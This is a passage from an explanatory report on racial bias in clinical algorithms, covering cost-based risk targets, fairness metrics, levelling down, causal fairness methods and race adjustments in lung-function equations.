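The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At a given score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the blood pressure difference would imply a 7.6% higher death rate, and the HbA1c difference a 30% higher one.

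Both results can hold because Black patients have lower health care costs than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found a difference of $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 when they held the specific illnesses constant. Suppose a White and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, and next year the White patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $1,801 less. An accurate cost predictor has to give the Black patient a lower score. A Black patient must therefore be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, and more accurate cost predictions would not change that.

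Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.20. They also cost more, at an average of $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. A hospital administrator who looked only at total spending would have missed the problem and might have concluded that Black patients were getting more than their share.

The pattern of care suggests that access was part of the problem. Both groups had insurance, but Black patients, despite being sicker, made fewer outpatient visits each year than white patients (4.31 compared with 4.94) and nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19). At the same level of health, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

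The study did not establish why, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two main causes. One is poverty, which makes it harder to find transport, leave work or arrange child care. The other is how Black patients and the health system interact, including discrimination, poor communication and mistrust. Better transport would do little about that part of the gap. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients with a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care.

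Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but they did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

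### Changing the target

Predicting cost made some sense, because these programmes exist partly to save money and insurers already hold detailed cost data. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. However, care management tends to save money by preventing emergencies, and it can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even someone who cared only about savings would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

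Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They tested each model on the third of the data they had held back. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

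| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter, but its share of avoidable costs barely changed and its share of chronic illness rose considerably. That is a small loss for a programme meant to manage chronic illness. The change required no special fairness technique and no information about race.

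The study's summary includes a larger and better-known estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a separate simulation of the original algorithm, in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair were equally healthy. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions that year, which no algorithm could know in advance. It measures how far the original scores were from matching health across races. A hospital that changed its algorithm's target should expect results closer to those in the table.

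The researchers also simulated filling the programme's actual number of places, enough for 1.3% of the sample. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs would have made the programme 17.2% Black, compared with 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. The latter figure is ten percentage points above the actual Black share of enrolment.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

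This is strong evidence that changing an algorithm's target can correct much of its error, particularly since the company had no obvious interest in confirming the problem. But the test used stored data and counted illnesses among patients with equal scores, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients any hospital enrolled or, assuming the programme works, how much healthier they became.

### What happened after 2019

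The study did not name the algorithm, but press reports identified it as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a 2019 report that New York's financial and health regulators had written to UnitedHealth about the algorithm. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

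In a 2023 conversation, the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer welcomed the idea of using algorithms to get help to people before they end up in hospital, but said that "a lot of the algorithms" used for this had the same huge bias. He told TIME the same year that such problems "are fixable" and that his team had worked with some of the companies to undo much of the bias.

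He discussed the subject again in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy research organization KFF. The episode covered the industry's progress since his study, but KFF's summary doesn't indicate whether AI is still biased. His 2023 remarks are clearer evidence of his view that this bias is widespread but that developers can remove much of it.

Few of the fairness fixes that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed changed the target. Hospitals may also find it harder to learn whether the tools they buy have this problem. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors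 and offers sample contract clauses for doing so. Knowing the target would be a useful start, since a hospital told only that a product predicts "risk" can't tell whether that means risk of illness or of high costs.

KFF's 2026 brief *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites the 2019 study, which remains a standard example, alongside a study of a scheduling algorithm that left Black patients waiting 33% longer than others. That algorithm used employment status, postcode, type of insurance and past missed appointments. Missed appointments, like the dropout code, can reflect poor access. Patients who had missed them for that reason then waited longer for care, which made their access worse.

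### When the target is a diagnosis

Whether a developer can avoid this problem by predicting illness instead of cost depends on how the illness was measured. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, uses diabetes to explain why.

Coots and colleagues built simple models of diabetes risk using data from about 18,000 adults in a US national health survey that ran from 2011 to 2018. The survey asked people whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes, and it also gave them a blood test. Combining the two to make the models' target makes sense because people whose treatment is working may have normal blood sugar, while people who have never seen a doctor about diabetes can only be identified by the test. Survey staff did the testing, so participants did not need a regular doctor to be counted as having diabetes.

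They contrast this with a target built only from the question about a doctor's diagnosis. A model trained on those answers would predict who gets diagnosed rather than who has diabetes, and it could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. This is a thought experiment with no measured error, but simple arithmetic shows what could happen.

US guidelines recommend a screening blood test for people whose estimated diabetes risk is at least 1.5%. Suppose two people from different groups each have a true risk of 2%, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of cases in the first person's group and 50% in the second's. A model trained on diagnoses would estimate their risks at about 1.8% and 1%, so only the first person would qualify for a test. If the second person has diabetes, it stays undiagnosed. A developer who later trains a model on the same clinic's records would again find few diagnosed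 cases in the second group and might take this as confirmation that its risk is low.

### What a better target repairs

In the care-management case, the results for the new models imply that switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions would give Black patients 267 of every 1,000 programme places instead of 141. The 126 patients who would lose their places would generally have less active chronic illness. Anyone who thinks the programme should serve the sickest patients therefore has good reason to support the switch, whatever they think about race.

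European employment law addresses a similar problem with pay. Weerts and colleagues explain that an employer who bases a new salary on someone's past salary may discriminate against women, because past salaries already reflect the gender pay gap. An EU directive now bars employers from asking applicants about their pay history. Similarly, when decisions about care are based on past medical spending, patients who got less before get less again, and the person making the decision can sincerely say that race or sex played no part.

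Changing the algorithm's target does not address the reasons Black patients had received less care. The $1,801 difference in spending between equally ill patients would remain at first. It might shrink for those who enrolled, because the programme provides extra appointments. A patient just below the cut-off would still have the same journey to the clinic, the same employer and the same doctor.

The cost data already contained evidence of that difference, but researchers needed separate health data to find it. When a hospital changes the algorithm's target, it can expose a gap in access that few people had noticed by publishing the comparison of spending at equal levels of illness. If it reports only that the algorithm's bias fell by 84%, readers could easily assume that unfairness in care fell by 84% too.

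### Why recorded illness can keep part of the error

The improved target in the manufacturer's retest was still partly a prediction of cost, so it probably kept some of the original bias. The health part was also weak because Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, which leave out conditions that no doctor has diagnosed.

Unrecorded illness among Black patients could make both the original problem and the remaining one larger than they appear. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients 3.8. If doctors had recorded every condition in the White patients but missed one in ten in the Black patients, the true average for Black patients would be 5.3, and the gap would be 40% instead of 26%. A model trained to predict recorded conditions would miss that extra illness, and so would the test that produced the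 84% figure.

Nobody knows the size of this error in the hospital's data. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, which gave doctors fewer chances to diagnose them, but they also made more emergency visits, which produce diagnoses too. The blood pressure and blood sugar results are somewhat reassuring because they don't depend on a doctor having chosen the right code. However, they still require the patient to have come in for a measurement, and people with no record at all are missing from all of these comparisons.

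A measurement given to everyone can still miss part of what patients need. Obermeyer's lecture slides, *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, give the example of knee arthritis. Among patients whose X-rays show the same grade of damage, those who are Black, poorer or less educated report more pain. Some researchers have looked to stress for an explanation, but the grade may instead miss some causes of pain in the knee itself. If so, a model trained to reproduce the grade would give these patients too low a priority for treatment, even if all of them had been X-rayed.

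Broadening what a score predicts can fix some omissions. Coots and colleagues describe how an early US heart-risk score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Anyone using it to judge overall heart risk would therefore have underestimated the risk to Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure, which improves the prediction but does not address why the condition is more common among Black Americans.

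Some prediction targets also reflect inequity even when the data are accurate. For example, some models for lung cancer screening predict how many years of life a person would gain from a scan. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. A model could predict fewer years gained for a Black patient because that patient is more likely to die early of something else. If the prediction is correct, correcting the records would not change it. Someone has to decide whether a shorter expected life, caused partly by unfair conditions, should lower a person's priority for a scan. Predicting lung cancer itself avoids that question but ignores how much each person stands to gain.

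Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a diagram of causes before choosing a target, and including access to care even if nobody has measured it. The developer can then vary the assumed effect of access and see how much the predictions change. In the two-group example, an evaluator who knew only that doctors had diagnosed between 50% and 90% of ill people in group B could report the first model's sensitivity there as between 40% and 72%, which is less precise than a single figure of 80% but correct.

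Kusner and Loftus also warn that if race or another group characteristic affects nearly everything in the diagram, an algorithmic solution "would paper over a system that needs fundamental change". The care-management data nearly fit this description, since race was associated with visits, diagnoses, treatment and spending. Still, the warning did not justify keeping cost as the target, which would have left sicker patients without the nurses and appointments.

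## Why equal accuracy across groups can mislead

Comparing an algorithm's accuracy across groups can mislead even if doctors have diagnosed everyone who is ill, so that the records contain no label bias. When one group is sicker than another, an excellent algorithm will usually still perform unequally between them, and a developer can equalize its results without making anyone healthier.

### One calibrated model, two sensitivities

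A hypothetical model gives each patient one of two scores. In both groups, low-score patients have a 10% risk of a serious complication in the next year and high-score patients have a 50% risk. A clinic flags only the high-score patients. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, but B has three times as many at high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-score patients (10% risk) | 800 | 400 |
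| High-score patients (50% risk) | 200 | 600 |
| People who have the complication | 180 | 340 |
| People with the complication whom the clinic flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 88% |
| False alarms among people without the complication | 12% | 45% |
| Flagged people who have the complication | 50% | 50% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups and the clinic applies the same rule to everyone, but the sensitivities differ because the groups contain different mixes of patients. Low-score patients have 80 of the 180 complications in group A, because there are so many of these patients, but only 40 of the 340 in group B.

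An evaluator who took the sensitivity gap as a sign of unfairness would conclude that the model was failing group A, although group B has nearly twice as many complications. The clinic could close the gap by also flagging 588 low-score patients in group A, chosen at random, raising sensitivity there to 88%. It could also stop flagging 222 high-score patients in group B, lowering sensitivity there to 56%. Either way, the annual report would show equal sensitivity, but group B would still have 600 high-risk people, and nobody would have learned whether their risk came from their age, their work or the closure of their nearest clinic.

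### Why the best predictor performs unequally

This example illustrates a general result. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies how fairness measures behave for the best possible model, which gives each patient the true average risk among people with the same recorded facts. Small samples and careless training can't explain a gap between groups in this model's results, so the gap must come from differences between the groups or from how the data were collected.

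The researchers use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects, to connect a patient's recorded facts, outcome and group. A two-headed arrow stands for unrecorded factors, such as living conditions, that differ between groups and affect health. The researchers don't treat group membership itself as a cause. The recorded facts cause the outcome in some graphs, as smoking causes lung cancer, and result from it in others, as a shadow on an X-ray results from pneumonia. The table gives an invented example of each of the four basic cases.

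| Case | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The recorded facts, but not the risk that goes with them | More people smoke in one group, but smoking is equally dangerous in both |
| Outcome shift | The risk among people with the same recorded facts | One group breathes dirtier air, which nobody recorded |
| Label shift | How common the illness is, but not how it appears | Pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
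| Presentation shift | How the illness appears, but not how common it is | Heart attacks are equally common but cause different symptoms |

Even the best possible predictor isn't guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of these cases. If it uses group membership, it will be calibrated within each group, but its sensitivity and false-alarm rate will generally differ between groups. Those error rates are sure to match only under label shift, and only if the model ignores group membership. For example, if pneumonia looks the same on X-rays in both groups, patients with pneumonia get the same spread of scores in each, so any cut-off catches the same share of them. However, a given shadow is more likely to be pneumonia in the group where pneumonia is more common, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk in that group.

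Using group membership improves the best possible predictions in every case except covariate shift. Under outcome shift, for instance, it makes them more accurate by partly standing in for the dirty air, which remains unmeasured.

Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction for every group serves the goal of fairness. That assumption is reasonable if people at higher risk benefit more from help and there is enough help for everyone. It is less convincing for an addiction programme whose nurses can call only a few of the patients a model flags.

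Members of the public may not expect equal accuracy either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), some participants learned that the accuracy achievable for two racial groups differed by 10%. They tended to rate a model that matched this difference as fairer than the alternatives. Accepting the difference may be reasonable when judging the model, but the conditions that cause it may still be unfair.

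### When people are missing from the data

Selection bias is distortion caused by systematic differences between the people in the data and the people the algorithm is meant to serve. An ill person may be missing from the records entirely, rather than recorded as healthy, as can happen with label bias.

A model can be accurate even when its data leaves some people out. For example, if a hospital sees few young adults but its model uses age, the predictions for young adults can still be correct. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model remains accurate for the whole population if people with the same inputs have the same risk whether or not they are in the data. This condition fails when illness itself affects who gets into the data. If that effect also differs by group, comparisons between groups become unreliable.

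In one simulation, healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data. People with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other, as might happen if sick people in the second group had trouble reaching a hospital. Of 200 people in each group whose true risk is 50%, about 100 would have the outcome.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people, of whom the data include | 100, of whom 50 | 100, of whom 25 |
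| Healthy people, of whom the data include | 100, of whom 80 | 100, of whom 80 |
| True risk | 50% | 50% |
| Risk in the data | 38% | 24% |

A model that learned from these data and used group membership would give the two groups scores of 38% and 24%. The second group would look healthier because more of its sick members were missing.

An evaluator with only the hospital's data would find the model calibrated in both groups. A conditional independence test, which checks whether group membership is still related to the outcome among people with the same score, would detect no relationship in that data. In the whole population, however, people with a score of 24% would have a true risk of 33% in the first group and 50% in the second. The evaluator would need outside information about who was missing, such as a household survey, to discover this.

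Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 50,000 simulated people who had been selected into the dataset and tested them on 20,000 from the whole population. The calibration errors matched their theory. The theory also predicts that if illness affects selection equally in both groups, a model that uses group membership will be wrong to the same extent in both. It could then pass a test of equal calibration even though its scores were wrong for everyone.

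Poor access to primary care can also make a group look healthier by adding less severely ill patients to the data. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes an analysis of intensive care in which minority patients had better survival than other patients when all other variables were equal. The proposed explanation was that people with poor access to primary care ended up in intensive care with less severe conditions, some of them preventable. A hospital that compared only survival might see this as evidence that it cared well for minority patients.

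Unequal treatment can distort a fairness test even when everyone is in the data. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 of 200 people in each group would have a heart attack without treatment. Half of group A then receive a drug that halves their risk, and nobody in group B does. Group A has 45 heart attacks and group B has 60, so the model seems to overestimate risk in group A and to be accurate in group B. A developer might lower the scores for group A when the real problem was that group B didn't get the drug. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) addresses this distortion by estimating what would have happened to patients without treatment and testing the model against those estimates.

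### Comparing groups at the same level of risk

To find out why a model performs unequally, Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing each group with a version of the whole population that they have reweighted to resemble it. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, which can be the recorded facts, the outcome or the model's score. Each person then gets a weight proportional to

P(group | V),

the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to the group. The evaluator subtracts the performance in the weighted population from the group's actual performance. If the difference is zero, the groups' different values of V can account for the unequal performance.

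In the two-group example, V could be the score. Group A has 800 of the 1,200 low-score patients and 200 of the 800 high-score patients, so low-score patients get a weight of two-thirds and high-score patients a weight of one-quarter. The weighted population then has the same mix of scores as group A and the same sensitivity, 56%. The same calculation for group B gives 88%, which also matches that group's sensitivity. The gap in sensitivity between the groups therefore comes entirely from the mix of scores.

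The method can also expose a real error. If high-score patients in group B had a 70% risk instead of the predicted 50%, 70% of flagged people in group B would have the complication, compared with 65% in the weighted population. The gap would show that equal scores did not mean equal risk.

Which variable to control for depends on the causal graph. Controlling for recorded facts generally explains unequal performance only under covariate shift. Controlling for the outcome explains it only under label shift, and only for models that don't use group membership. Controlling for the score explains it for the best possible model that uses group membership, in every case without selection bias. Results from simulations with 20,000 test cases for each graph generally matched these predictions.

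The researchers also tried the method on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, as 51% of Black people and 30% of White people in the data did. Adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other recorded facts generally did not explain the differences in performance. Those facts explained more of the differences in a second task, predicting who earned over $50,000. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data and neither task was clinical, so the results show that the method can be used on real records, but not how well it works in a hospital.

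A difference of zero can also be misleading. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model that ignores group membership passes the test that controls for recorded facts, because it is equally poor for similar people in both groups. *KAISEN* (2026) warns more generally that a clean audit result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or a group had too few people for the auditor to detect a disparity.

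Controlling for risk could itself mask an inequity. A hospital could truthfully report that differences in risk "explain" the gap in sensitivity, and its board might treat the matter as settled without asking why so many people in group B are at high risk. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using weighted evaluations alongside ordinary group-by-group results. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) consider group-by-group evaluation essential before a hospital adopts a model.

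### Levelling down

Developers sometimes reach equality by serving one group worse without serving another better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine an algorithm for lung cancer risk that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developer first flags more Black patients, accepting more false alarms to find more cancers. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some high-risk White patients as low risk. More White patients then go without follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

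Developers can do this unintentionally because they usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness target, and changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. In the two-group example, high-score patients each have a 50% chance of having the complication, so the clinic could stop flagging 222 of them in group B with no expected loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy would stay at 74%, whereas flagging 588 low-score patients in group A would reduce it to about 50%. A developer who wanted equal sensitivity with the smallest loss of accuracy would therefore choose to miss 111 more complications in the sicker group. Overall accuracy gives a missed complication and an unnecessary phone call equal weight, which few patients would accept.

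Taking those 222 calls from group B would at least benefit someone if the clinic gave the calls to low-score patients in group A. They would reach about 22 people who were going to have the complication, though that would not make up for missing 111 in group B.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission, and added penalties of varying strength for differences between groups. They tested 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and patient attribute, using data from Stanford's hospitals, an intensive care unit and a US insurance database with more than eight million eligible patients. With few exceptions, stronger penalties on unequal error rates made the models perform worse in every group.

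Penalties that pushed the groups towards the same distribution of scores had more varied effects. In the Stanford data, one of them improved readmission predictions for Black patients, raising their AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of imposing fairness might reduce performance less than their penalties did, but they warn that a fairness requirement without knowledge of the setting offers little more than a "veneer of neutrality". In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), Shah said of such fixes, "You might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody."

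In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026), Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues built a model to predict heart attacks and penalized differences in its error rates between men and women. The result was extreme: the model's AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.479, which is no better than guessing. Such a model can have equal error rates for men and women because its predictions are useless for both groups.

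Other fixes do much less damage. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested reweighting and an error-rate constraint on models that read medical images. Performance stayed mostly stable, and bias in the chest X-ray models tended to fall slightly. Levelling down is therefore a risk to check for in each case.

Checking whether a fairness fix made any group worse off requires each group's results before and after the fix. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. The gaps shrank because one group's results improved and the other's got worse. Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell who gained or lost. The problem also occurs outside experiments. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in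 Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement evened out who saw certain ads but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare levelling down to what Jackson, Mississippi, did when ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools. The city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. But the researchers don't always reject levelling down. When same-sex couples were seeking the right to marry in Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. This temporary loss put pressure on the state to change its law. Making a cancer algorithm worse is unlikely to create similar pressure, especially if the hospital reports only that its results are now equal.

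They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which set a level of performance the algorithm must reach in every group. *OxEnsemble* (2025) also describes these constraints as often more suitable for medicine, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy some tests of equality. If the clinic in the two-group example required at least 80% sensitivity, it would need to flag about 440 more people in group A, and 396 of those flags would be false alarms. Sensitivity in group B would stay at 88%. A minimum rate prevents the clinic from neglecting one group to match another, but someone has to pay for the extra calls, and group B still has 600 people at high risk.

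### Separating discrimination from access

Path-specific causal fairness is an attempt to find out where a difference between groups comes from. Kashyap and colleagues use a template called the standard fairness model, from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). It sorts the data into the sensitive attribute, the outcome, factors that the attribute influences and that in turn affect the outcome, and background factors that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. A difference between groups then has three parts:

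- The direct effect is the change in the outcome if someone's recorded race or gender changed but their medical history stayed the same.
- The indirect effect is the change that comes from having the medical history typical of one group instead of the other.
- The spurious effect is the difference that comes from the background factors.

Kashyap and colleagues included the frequency of health care visits as a background factor, a rough stand-in for access to care and trust in it. They then examined gender differences in predicting heart attacks and lupus, and differences between Black and White patients in predicting diabetes and schizophrenia. For schizophrenia, they used Medicaid records of people already diagnosed with psychosis. Earlier research had found that doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients.

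The table shows the direct and spurious effects in percentage points. Positive values mean Black patients have a higher chance of a diagnosis or prediction of schizophrenia.

| | Direct effect | Spurious effect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in the data | 1.8 | −1.6 | |
| Model without a fix | 12.0 | −6.9 | 0.759 |
| Model using inputs chosen for accuracy and similarity between groups | No clear effect | −6.3 | 0.758 |
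| Model without the inputs that differed most between groups | No clear effect | −4.2 | 0.698 |

Choosing inputs that were both predictive and similar across groups removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy. The spurious effect, which includes the influence of visit frequency, barely changed. A developer who reported only that the model no longer relied directly on race would leave out the spurious effect. Reporting the effects separately shows this remaining difference, which a single fairness score can hide.

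The jump from 1.8 to 12 points may overstate how much the model widened the gap between groups. The researchers chose a cut-off that balanced sensitivity against false alarms, and such a cut-off can flag many more people than have the disease, which leaves more room for groups to differ.

The method also depends on putting each factor in the right category. Race is not supposed to influence background factors. If segregation left Black neighbourhoods with fewer clinics, visit frequency is partly a consequence of how society treats race, so its influence belongs in the indirect effect. Visit counts also reflect both access and need, because sick people see doctors more often. The word "spurious" could even lead a hospital to dismiss the part of the difference most closely tied to access.

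Someone must also decide which effects are unfair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which causal paths are admissible. A hospital could class differences in access as admissible, remove only the direct effect, and declare its model fair. Kashyap and colleagues instead choose which effects to reduce based on what researchers know about each disease. They recommend consulting clinical experts before choosing a final model.

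Another assumption is that no unmeasured factor links the categories. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) describes how hidden factors can connect the sensitive attribute to the outcome, medical history or background factors, and so distort the estimate of the corresponding effect. Access to care is a likely example. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) points out that structural inequality is hard to represent with a single variable because it acts through many relationships at once.

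Even with the right categories, the effects are hard to estimate. When Kashyap and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients with 750 medical variables each, their estimates of the direct effect were off by an average of 79%. With 100,000 patients and only the most predictive fifth of the variables, the average error fell to 11%. Selecting variables this way reduced errors in most of their simulations but increased them in some. The estimates also depend on the causal graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Rahmani, 2026) compares two graphs for heart failure, one of which an algorithm inferred from the data. The estimated effect through ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, differed between the graphs by 1.2 percentage points, which is close to the size of the direct effect in the schizophrenia diagnoses.

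It is also unclear what it means to change a person's race and nothing else, since race is bound up with family, neighbourhood and how other people treat that person. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis because it does not accept the assumptions needed to treat race as something that can be changed on its own. It also shows that selection bias undermines several causal fairness methods. Kashyap and colleagues could study only people with medical records, and for schizophrenia they required at least three years of records. That rule makes the diagnoses more reliable, but it probably excluded many people whose Medicaid coverage had lapsed.

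## What adding or removing race in treatment formulas can hide

Many formulas that doctors use every day contain a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. In a lung test, a technician can change only the recorded race by picking a different option from a menu, though philosophers may doubt that anyone can change a person's actual race and leave everything else the same.

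A race term in a treatment formula can hide inequity by treating the effects of bad living conditions as normal for a group. Removing the term can also hide inequity if the formula then underestimates the risk of people whom those conditions have made sicker. In 2020, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones in the New England Journal of Medicine, drew wide attention to the first danger and urged doctors to reconsider race in 13 clinical algorithms. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson note in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) that one concern was that these terms can move Black patients into lower risk categories and so reduce their access to screening and other preventive care.

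### How a lung test makes disadvantage look normal

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, both in total and in the first second. A reading in litres means little on its own, because tall people have larger lungs than short people and capacity declines with age. The test therefore has four steps:

1. The machine measures the volume of air.
2. Software calculates the volume expected of a healthy nonsmoker of the same age, sex and height and, in older equations, the same race.
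3. The software divides the measured volume by the expected volume to give a percentage.
4. A doctor or official compares that percentage with a cut-off for a diagnosis, a job or a disability payment.

The race adjustment happens in the second step. According to *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, US spirometers apply an adjustment of 10% to 15% for patients labelled Black and 4% to 6% for those labelled Asian.

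Suppose a White man and a Black man, both veterans of the same age and height, each breathe out 2.6 litres in the first second. The older equation predicts 4.0 litres for the White man and 10% less, or 3.6 litres, for the Black man. A newer, race-neutral equation averages across racial groups and predicts 3.8 litres for both. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives a 10% disability rating to someone at 71% to 80% of the predicted volume and a 30% rating at 56% to 70%.

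| | Black veteran | White veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volume | 2.6 litres | 2.6 litres |
| Expected volume, race-based equation | 3.6 litres | 4.0 litres |
| Percentage of expected | 72% | 65% |
| Disability rating | 10% | 30% |
| Expected volume, race-neutral equation | 3.8 litres | 3.8 litres |
| Percentage of expected | 68% | 68% |
| Disability rating | 30% | 30% |

Under the race-based equation, the Black veteran gets a lower rating than the White veteran with the same lung function, which at 2023 rates would cost him about $4,100 a year. But the race-neutral equation would lower some White veterans' ratings. One who breathed out 2.75 litres, for example, would go from 69% to 72% of the expected volume, and his rating would fall from 30% to 10%.

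The lower expected volume comes from measurements of Black people who seemed healthy. If many of them grew up with dirty air or poor nutrition, their lungs may already have been harmed. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which draws on cases from the Veterans Health Administration, considers such exposures a more plausible explanation than innate differences. It calls the race terms poor proxies for these exposures.

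A group-specific norm can hide harm that affects the whole group. In an extreme hypothetical case, air pollution reduces the lung capacity of every resident of a district by 0.4 litres. An equation fitted to the residents lowers the expected volume by the same amount, so a typical resident scores 100%. If worsening pollution reduces lung capacity by another 0.2 litres, refitting the equation brings the typical score back to 100%. Someone who read only the percentages would not learn that the whole district was losing lung capacity.

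Race correction goes back to slavery. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes how Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, found about 20% lower lung function in enslaved Black Americans than in free White Americans and presented this as proof that Black people were suited to slavery. Black scholars, including the mathematician Kelly Miller, disputed this kind of reasoning, but the belief persisted. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and White men without properly accounting for their living conditions. Manufacturers then built a modified version of that figure into spirometers around the world.

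The evidence mostly suggests that a low lung function reading is about as serious for a Black patient as for a White patient with the same reading. If smaller lungs were harmless in Black people, the Black patient should do better. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarizes research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality regardless of race. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) studied two groups of smokers and found that race-specific equations were no better than equations without race at modelling breathlessness or the lung damage visible on scans. The equations without race moved up to 19% of the Black participants into a more severe class of disease.

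### What race-neutral lung equations change

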